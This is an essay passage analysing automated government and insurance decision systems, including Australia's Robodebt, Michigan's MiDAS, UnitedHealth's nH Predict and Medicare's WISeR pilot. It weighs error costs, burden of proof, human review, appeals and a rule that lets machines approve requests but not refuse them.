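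People who never saw the letter fared no better. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, and many former recipients had moved. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people reply online. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, add that recipients assumed a person had checked the debts and that the debts were therefore right.

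Putting the burden of proof on the individual can be reasonable. Tax offices expect receipts for claimed expenses, but they say so in advance, and the taxpayer usually has the receipts. Here the department had legal powers to get records from employers, while the recipient could only ask for them.

The burden of proof also determines who loses when there is no evidence. When payslips are missing, some real overpayments go uncollected if the department has to prove the debt, and some people pay money they don't owe if the recipient has to disprove it. Since evidence was missing in most cases, the choice of who bore the burden probably affected more results than any detail of the software.

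### The debts and the settlements

By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid. The court held that the debts were invalid because the department had relied on averaging without other evidence, so nobody knows how many were also factually wrong.

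Holmes found that the government had reason to doubt the scheme from the start. In 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely stating that officials would assess income the same way as before. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

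The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. The 2021 judgment approved a further A$112 million for people who had paid. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants appealed and the government agreed to pay more. Beach (2026) approved the new settlement on 23 June in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It provides an additional A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 registered claimants will share this (The New Daily, *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each. People who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

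The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to compare what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. In some cases the system spread three months' earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within about ten days, the system could automatically find her guilty of fraud.

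A mismatch can show that one of two records is wrong, but fraud also requires an intention to deceive, and an earnings record contains very little evidence of that. State law allowed the agency to reclaim the money and add a fraud penalty of up to four times the amount. A supposed overpayment of $1,000 could therefore become a debt of $5,000 before interest, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds. Its revenue from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*.

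Reported error rates for MiDAS vary. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of those the state had reviewed were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) explained that this figure covered cases the computer had decided. The Psyche essay cites a later investigation, which found that about 85% of 40,195 automated fraud findings were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of findings were false.

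These are rates among people the agency accused, not among everyone who claimed benefits. Suppose the agency had handled a million claims in this period. The roughly 34,000 false findings the computer made alone would then be errors in only 3.4% of claims. If the system had made no other errors, it would have been more than 96% accurate, even though 85% of the people it accused were wrongly accused. An agency that reports only its overall accuracy can therefore hide how often its accusations are wrong.

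The 44% figure suggests that staff caught many mistakes, but it does not show how many, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. It is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The Psyche essay compares it to flipping a coin, and asks whether any affordable method could find fraud reliably without accusing so many innocent people.

Michigan agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and, in 2022, to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The state later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS, which, according to Bridge Michigan, was designed to operate without human oversight.

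### Fixed rules and machine learning

Both systems worked mainly by fixed rules. Robodebt divided annual earnings by the number of fortnights because people had decided that it should, not because it had been trained on past cases. Sheehy and Ng use welfare data matching as an example of a system with preprogrammed rules rather than one that learns from data. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". In MiDAS, people had also written the rules that led from a mismatch or a missing reply to a finding of fraud, although the Psyche essay calls its fraud detector a predictive tool.

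The two scandals are therefore poor evidence about how often machine learning makes mistakes. A model trained on debts that officers had properly checked might have learned that students and casual workers often show a mismatch without owing anything, and might not have flagged most of them. If it had been trained on Robodebt's own debts instead, it would have learned to repeat the error.

Much of what went wrong could still happen with AI. An agency that uses a model can also send out decisions faster than its staff can answer questions about them, leave people to prove the model wrong, and save money by not looking closely. The fault might be harder to detect. Simple arithmetic was enough to show that A$13,000 divided by 26 did not match the shop worker's real earnings. A model that combines hundreds of variables might be wrong about casual workers without containing any one rule that a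 lawyer could point to.

A better model would not have solved the legal problem either, because the statute made benefits depend on what a person had actually earned in a fortnight. A prediction that people with similar records usually owe money could help an officer choose which files to open, but it would not show what a particular person had earned.

### Small debts and large totals

The cost-of-error rule depends on how a mistake affects the person, and for many people a single Robodebt letter might have seemed minor. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three years of records and expected them to produce A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. An official who applied the $2,000 ceiling from the earlier examples to that average would have let the machine decide.

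Adding up the losses is not enough to answer this official, because a million people could each lose one dollar without any of them suffering serious harm. Robodebt was different partly because it sent letters to so many people that some were bound to be in desperate circumstances. If a demand for A$1,270 would be disastrous for one person in 200, 866,857 reviews would reach more than 4,300 such people.

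Sending more letters also makes each mistake slower to correct. Suppose an office can settle 500 objections a week. If the department sends 1,000 letters a week and 10% of people object, the staff can easily keep up. If it sends 20,000, there are 2,000 objections a week and the backlog grows by 1,500. After ten weeks, 15,000 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait 30 weeks for a correction that could have taken a few days. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

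An agency could limit the number of letters to what its staff can handle, and send more only after checking the first few thousand. This would deal with the problem more directly than applying the rule to the whole programme, which would mean asking how many people the programme will affect and what would happen if it were wrong about most of them. Applying the rule that way would probably have stopped Robodebt, but it would also make almost every large government system high-stakes, including one that issues parking fines, and so forbid automation where it saves the most work.

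### The same mistake for everyone

Because a faulty program repeats its mistake in every case its rule covers, the total number of mistakes is harder to predict than when officials err separately. Suppose an agency has 100,000 cases and each official errs 5% of the time, independently of the others. They will almost certainly make between 4,800 and 5,200 mistakes. If one program decides every case instead, and there is a 5% chance that its rule is wrong for everybody, the expected number of mistakes is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

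Under Posner's method of adding up expected costs, the two arrangements would be equal if harm rose in proportion to the number of mistakes, but the backlog example suggests that 100,000 mistakes at once do more than 20 times the harm of 5,000. That is a reason to prefer the officials even when the average error rates are the same, and to try a program on a small group before using it on everyone. The department failed to do this properly. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without evaluating the earlier trials, and put off testing the screens with users until 2017.

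A mistake is easier to undo when it is the same in every affected case. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could refund 381,000 people, most of whom had never appealed. If thousands of officials had made unrelated mistakes, someone would have had to examine each file.

But the people in charge have to be willing to act. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them. In 2019 a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

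A right to contest thus helped some of the people who used it but left the rule in place. The Psyche essay argues for audits of whole systems because individual complaints give a distorted picture of how a system performs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both a clear path to review for each person and a body with power to audit automated systems. It also wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better than they deal with the structural causes of such failures.

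Officials can also all make the same mistake if they follow the same instruction. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version of Robodebt and relied on the same tax data when people did not respond. Putting a person in charge of each file would not have prevented the error if the department had told that person to average income. But it might have slowed the scheme down and given staff more chances to notice that the debts made no sense.

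### When a data match decides the case

Checking whether two numbers agree is clerical work, and few people would insist that a human decide it. The department had done it for years without much controversy. Robodebt used almost the same comparison, but a mismatch could now lead to a debt without further investigation. Nobody could have judged how serious the data match was from the calculation alone, because its effect depended on what happened afterwards.

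Other countries' tests might not have caught Robodebt. Germany's no-discretion test might have let a machine apply the averaging formula if a statute permitted it, and Canada's directive exempts programs that only perform calculations. An Australian official could have described Robodebt as a tool that only divided one number by another. The Court of Justice's approach to credit scores works better here, because it would treat a data match as part of the decision if the match largely determines whether someone receives a demand for money, whatever the department calls it.

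The penalties had the same fault, but more seriously. To charge the extra 10%, the department needed good evidence that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in her income. Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered this requirement when designing the scheme. Michigan's agency went further and treated a mismatch or an unanswered questionnaire as proof of dishonesty. A clerk may reasonably record that a form is missing, but calling someone a fraud because of it is a judgement about her character.

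### What a hearing would have added

Someone with an instrumental view of procedure can say that Robodebt and MiDAS failed because they were inaccurate, and that Robodebt was also illegal. In the formula for weighing accuracy against procedure, an error rate as high as MiDAS's rules out using the machine even if V is zero.

This reply is largely correct, so the two scandals cannot prove the non-instrumental view. But the reply can make the missing procedure seem less important than it was. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that a lack of explanations, appeals and similar protections is a root cause of harm in many automated systems, and has been especially common where governments accuse people of welfare fraud. In the shop worker's case, for example, averaging took the place of asking her when she had worked. An officer who asked would have learned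 in a minute that the debt was false.

Such a conversation would also have been worth its cost. If a call costs A$60 in an officer's time and prevents a false demand for A$2,860, the department should call whenever more than about 2% of its demands are false. Counting the recipient's distress would strengthen the case.

This may not require a human. A better online form could have asked which fortnights the person had worked, and a program could have used the answer. The department would still have needed staff to help people who could not use the website, had no payslips or never received the letter. Sheehy and Ng would go further and send every negative decision about benefits to a human administrator.

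The people whose debts were accurate are a better test of the two views. The department had calculated the debts of about 202,000 class action members from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. They got no money from the 2021 settlement, because their debts were not based on averaging, and the judge thought their legal claims were weak. If they owed what the department said, a hearing would not have reduced the amount. But they could still have learned there how the debt arose, and explained an honest mistake before anyone treated them as cheats.

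Holmes thought the process was unreasonable even for people who owed significant sums, because the demands came suddenly, years after they might have spent the money, and they could not get clear information about what they owed and why. Someone with an instrumental view can accept some of this, since a person who understands her debt may find it easier to arrange repayments she can afford. But on that view, if the amount and repayment terms were right, she has no obvious reason to object that nobody explained the debt or listened to her reply.

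## Health insurance: letting machines approve but not refuse

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS did most of their harm by demanding money from people who did not owe it. If they had instead missed some real overpayments, the two governments would have lost revenue, but nobody would have had to prove their innocence. This suggests a narrower version of the cost-of-error rule, under which a machine may approve a request but only a human may refuse it. American health insurance now has several examples of this approach.

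Insurers often require *prior authorisation*, which means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment to be sure of payment. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, lets private insurers run plans called Medicare Advantage. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, these plans decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million, or about 6%. Software that could recognise most of the valid requests would do most of this work without refusing anyone.

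### Why an approval is different

A wrongful refusal harms one identifiable person, who may be in pain and unable to pay for the treatment. A wrongful approval usually does less harm, and the insurer spreads its cost over everyone who pays premiums or taxes. The patient can also turn down a treatment she doesn't need, but she can't grant herself coverage that the insurer has refused.

Approvals and refusals also differ in how much the lost procedure matters to the person. Someone who gets what she asked for has no grounds for refusal to contest and little use for a hearing, so V, the value of the lost procedure, is close to zero for her. The EU's 1995 directive made a similar distinction by letting companies automate contract decisions that gave applicants what they wanted.

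Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $10,000, a wrongful grant costs $1,000, and a reviewer who is always right costs $60 per case. Let p be the chance that a request is valid. Approving it without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $1,000, and refusing it without review has an expected cost of p × $10,000. Automatic approval is cheaper than review when p is above 94%, but automatic refusal is cheaper only when p is below 0.6%, so a person should decide the cases in between.

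These costs support something close to the approve-but-not-refuse rule, though the machine could refuse the most hopeless requests. Anyone who thinks a hearing is worth at least $60 to a person facing refusal would send those requests to a human too. If each mistake cost $1,000, the thresholds would be 94% and 6%, and the value of the hearing would be the only reason to treat refusals differently from approvals.

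### nH Predict and California's law

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate sued in federal court in Minnesota, blaming nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others.

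The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these refusals, but that those who did won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth was still defending the case in September 2026, and Humana, another large insurer, faced a similar case over the same program.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), passed in 2024, took effect in January 2025. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and that a licensed professional must decide whether care is medically necessary. According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, an insurer's software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. That requirement seems aimed at the kind of prediction nH Predict makes.

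It is less clear whether the law lets software approve care by itself. The list of things AI may not do leaves out approval, but the law reserves determinations of medical necessity for professionals, and approving a treatment as medically necessary is such a determination. An earlier version of the bill required a doctor to supervise AI decisions that "approve, modify, or deny" care, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Senator Becker's office, which promoted the bill, argued in a statement that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's medical history. This is as much a reason to doubt the software's approvals as its refusals, so supporters of letting software approve but not refuse care have to rely on the different consequences of wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

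### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used to require prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for about a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. A doctor can skip the request, but Medicare will then review her claim before paying it.

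CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states almost exactly the rule that machines may approve but not refuse. The agency wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

The rule also suggests that when the software doesn't work, requests should be approved by default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. According to EFF, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned a month before the launch that its system was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the system was ready. This might have wasted money, but refusing every request would have been much worse for patients.

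HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study that compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. Over the pilot's first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services in the pilot by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The harm from the pilot's wrong approvals and wrong refusals is therefore still unknown.

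Several attempts to stop WISeR have failed. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May 2026 that CMS should have sent the plan to Congress before starting. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. WISeR was still running in November under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December.

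### When an approval does harm

Wrongful grants can be expensive. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts Medicare's improper payments in 2026 at $63 billion, about $900 for each of the 70 million people the programme covers. Some of this money paid for proper care with missing paperwork, so the waste is smaller than the total, but it is still a loss even when spread over many people.

A wrongful approval can cost more than a wrongful refusal, as with skin substitutes. Medicare's average spending on them rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. At that price, one wrongful approval costs more than twice the $10,000 assumed above for a wrongful refusal. Automatic approval could also attract fraud, because a dishonest supplier who learned which descriptions the software accepts could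 use them for every patient. Checking a random sample of approvals would help without delaying anyone's treatment.

A wrong approval can also harm the patient. CMS points out that an unnecessary procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection. The patient can refuse in principle, but she probably relies on the doctor who recommended the procedure, and she may take the approval as a second opinion in its favour.

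Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers have sued UnitedHealth over allegedly improper approvals of claims (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). Their health plans are self-insured, which means that the employer pays for its workers' care and the insurer only handles the claims. An insurer that approves too much in such a plan is spending the employer's money, whether or not AI had any part in the approvals.

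Outside insurance, wrongly granting a request can injure someone other than the applicant. If a licensing office's software wrongly renews the licence of a driver who can barely see, a pedestrian may die. Bail is also a grant, and a defendant released by mistake may assault someone. A rule that lets machines grant requests freely is justified only if grants are harmless, which is not true in these cases.

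### Fixed budgets and humanitarian aid

Letting machines approve but not refuse makes the least difference where the number of places is fixed. If a clinic has 30 places and software approves 30 patients, the next patient doesn't get a place, even though no machine has refused her. The clinic can ask a human to sign her refusal, but the human has no decision to make because every place is taken.

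*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for distributing humanitarian aid, applies a similar rule under a fixed budget. The system may queue people for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. Nowak's reasoning resembles the cost-of-error rule. He thinks technology can change aid work quickly where a mistake wastes a trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake deprives someone of aid.

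The software ranks households, predicts how aid would help them, and plans a queue that fits the budget. A person sets the weights for seven ethical criteria, can veto the result, and can ask why a household ranks where it does. Nowak has trained the system only on invented people whose preferences he fixed in advance. It recovered those preferences well, which shows that the method can find an existing pattern, but this doesn't show that its rankings would be fair to real families.

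There is far too little aid for everyone in the queue. Nowak cites a United Nations plan for 2026 that counts 239 million people in need, while its most urgent part would reach 87 million. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025. When money is this short, a low place in the queue has the same effect as a refusal. If an agency can help 300 of 1,000 families and its staff work down the list until the money runs out, the family in 600th place gets no aid but never receives a refusal. It therefore has no decision to appeal, and may be worse off than a family that a machine openly rejected with reasons.

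In a cash programme in Togo, the two errors were directly connected. Officials used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In the rural evaluation that Nowak cites, 47% of the households the model selected were among the poorest, and the model found 47% of the poorest. At those rates, if there were 100 households and 29 payments, about 14 payments would go to the poorest households and 15 to better-off ones. Fifteen of the poorest would then get nothing, because each wrongful grant uses up a payment that one of them should have had.

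In such cases, forbidding the machine to reject people doesn't limit it to harmless decisions, because its ranking determines who is rejected. Staff could review families just above and just below the point where the money runs out, since moving one of them a few places would change who gets help. They could also check a random sample from the bottom of the list, where the software might have badly misread a family's circumstances. Both checks take time, but far less than judging all 1,000 families by hand.

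### Delay as refusal

Insurance decisions can also be delayed. Under WISeR, a contractor should normally answer within three days, but EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. Hanson reports that 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter in February 2026, some for as long as 23 days. Many of the delays came from unfinished websites and missing paperwork, so the AI can't fairly be blamed for all of them.

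According to Senator Cantwell's office, a hospital association in Washington state found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old resident, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that the contractor refused the injection after three weeks and that approval took another four. If an official counted only final outcomes, his case would appear as a correct approval, even though he had spent seven weeks in pain.

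Reserving refusals for humans can make delays worse. Software approves the easy requests within seconds, and the rest wait for a clinician. If she handles 50 requests a day and the software sends her 60, the backlog grows by 10 a day. The company is still obeying the rule, and it saves money if some patients give up.

California's law partly deals with this by forbidding AI to delay care as well as deny it. It also limits urgent decisions to 72 hours, according to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). A stronger rule would treat a request as approved if nobody had decided it by the deadline. The insurer would then have to cover treatment it was late to review, including some that was unnecessary. A bill that the House passed on 2 December 2026 would let the health department set time limits for Medicare Advantage, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami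 Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access* (2026). The Senate had not yet considered it.

### Whether the human really decides

A person can sign a refusal without thinking about the case. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, the system let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. If the allegation is true, a qualified human made every refusal but could not have read the patients' records.

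A reviewer may also have time to think but no real freedom to disagree. In 2023, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's predictions, according to internal documents. For a 20-day stay, that margin is about five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so an employee who thought a patient needed another week had a strong reason to keep quiet.

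Even without such pressure, people may defer to a machine. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of WISeR argue overworked clinicians will do so. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Criminal court judges often overrode risk scores, but staff in Michigan let many false fraud findings through.

Under WISeR in Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first submission, rising to 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If the physicians saw the other 38 of every 100 requests, they approved 22 and refused 16, so they don't seem to have deferred blindly to the software. But some of those 22 may have been approved because the patient's doctor sent a missing document, without the reviewer having to disagree with the software. The figures also come from one contractor.

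Reviewers who overrule a machine can make its decisions worse, as Huq's probation officers and many of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. The approve-but-not-refuse rule limits this danger because reviewers can only turn refusals into grants. Suppose software proposes 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. A mediocre reviewer reverses 10 of the wrong refusals, but also 8 of the 80 correct ones. At the costs assumed earlier, she prevents $100,000 of harm from wrongful refusals and causes $8,000 of harm from wrongful grants, and her time costs $6,000. She is worth employing even though almost half of her reversals are mistakes.

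That calculation assumes that wrongful grants do little harm. But in the humanitarian queue, all 18 people would need places that the agency had planned to give to someone else. It also assumes that the reviewer sometimes disagrees. If she reverses nothing, the patients get the same refusals as before, now signed by a doctor.

### Who profits from a refusal

CMS pays each WISeR contractor a share of the money its reviews save Medicare. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the share at up to 25% and reports that the agency's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

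CMS has built in some protection. A contractor loses its payment for a refusal if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, must process repeated requests at its own expense, and can lose its contract if it makes too many mistakes. But EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%.

To estimate the effect of these penalties, suppose a refusal saves Medicare $2,000 and the contractor's share is $500. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* describes an analysis of limited insurance data in which people appealed against 7% of denied claims and won two thirds of those appeals. At those rates, the contractor would lose about 5% of its payments to appeals. With the maximum 10% penalty as well, it would still expect about $430 for each refusal, while an approval would earn it nothing. Paying the same fee for approvals and refusals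 would remove the incentive to refuse. CMS already reimburses the regional contractors that normally handle Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews.

### Who appeals

An appeal might correct a careless reviewer's mistake, but most people never appeal. Medicare Advantage patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of refusals in 2023, and plans reversed more than 80% of those they reconsidered. As in *Mathews*, the reversal rate among appeals probably overstates how often the original decisions were wrong. Appeals corrected roughly 307,000 refusals, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. If more than 11% of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, the appeal system missed more mistakes than it corrected.

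WISeR makes an appeal especially hard for patients without savings. DLA Piper (2026) explains that nobody can appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim. Before then, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, but to appeal, somebody has to risk paying for the treatment. Lokken's family was able to pay for nearly a year of care while they disputed the refusal, but many families could not.

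Huq expected people with money and education to appeal more often, and a rule that requires treatment first seems likely to widen that gap. This is an inference rather than direct evidence on who appeals. The nearest finding is from a survey of 997 American adults, summarised in epocrates' *When patients step in on prior authorization, care delays rise* (2026). Patients and carers who dealt with prior authorisation themselves were more likely to report delays and denied care. But some of them probably got involved because the request had already run into problems, so the survey doesn't show that their involvement caused the delays.

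### What a reviewer would need

Defenders of human review can reply that all this is an argument for better reviewers. The time required would be manageable. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans refused in 2023 would take about 533,000 hours, or the work of roughly 270 full-time staff. The true number would be higher because reviewers would also have to read the requests they approved. Even 1,000 reviewers would be a small workforce for a system that handles 50 million requests a year.

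Reviewers would also need the authority to disagree with the software without being punished. Regulators could bar insurers from setting targets based on the software's predictions, and could plant test cases in which its proposed refusal is known to be wrong. If a reviewer signs those refusals too, her signature on the others is little evidence that they are right. Asking her to record her own view before she sees the software's answer would make it harder for her to copy it.

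The software could also send human reviewers only the cases where its confidence is low. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes this kind of abstention among its recommended safeguards. Abstention would give reviewers more time for hard cases, but it depends on the software detecting when it might be wrong. Robodebt's averaging produced an exact figure for the shop worker's debt, with no sign that it might be wrong. Abstention also conflicts with the approve-but-not-refuse rule unless the software sends its confident refusals to reviewers too.

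These measures would improve accuracy, which could be enough for someone with an instrumental view of procedure. On the non-instrumental view, a person should also listen to the patient, and a review of a file can be careful and correct without giving the patient any chance to speak. WISeR comes closest to meeting this requirement by letting the patient's doctor request a discussion with the reviewer when she resubmits a refused request. The doctor then speaks for the patient much as a lawyer speaks for a defendant. But the discussion comes after the first refusal, and the doctor must have time for it.

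Human review doesn't guarantee a fair procedure, even if machines can't supply one. WISeR's rules required a clinician to review every refusal, but its Washington contractor sent out blank or incomplete decision letters, according to complaints that CMS passed on to the contractor. A patient who got one had a human decision but no reasons she could answer. Software would have given her more of a hearing if it had told her which test result was missing and let her doctor send it before any refusal took effect. The software could not take responsibility for refusing her, as Susienka asks of people who make grave decisions, but a doctor who signs 3,600 refusals in an hour doesn't take responsibility either.
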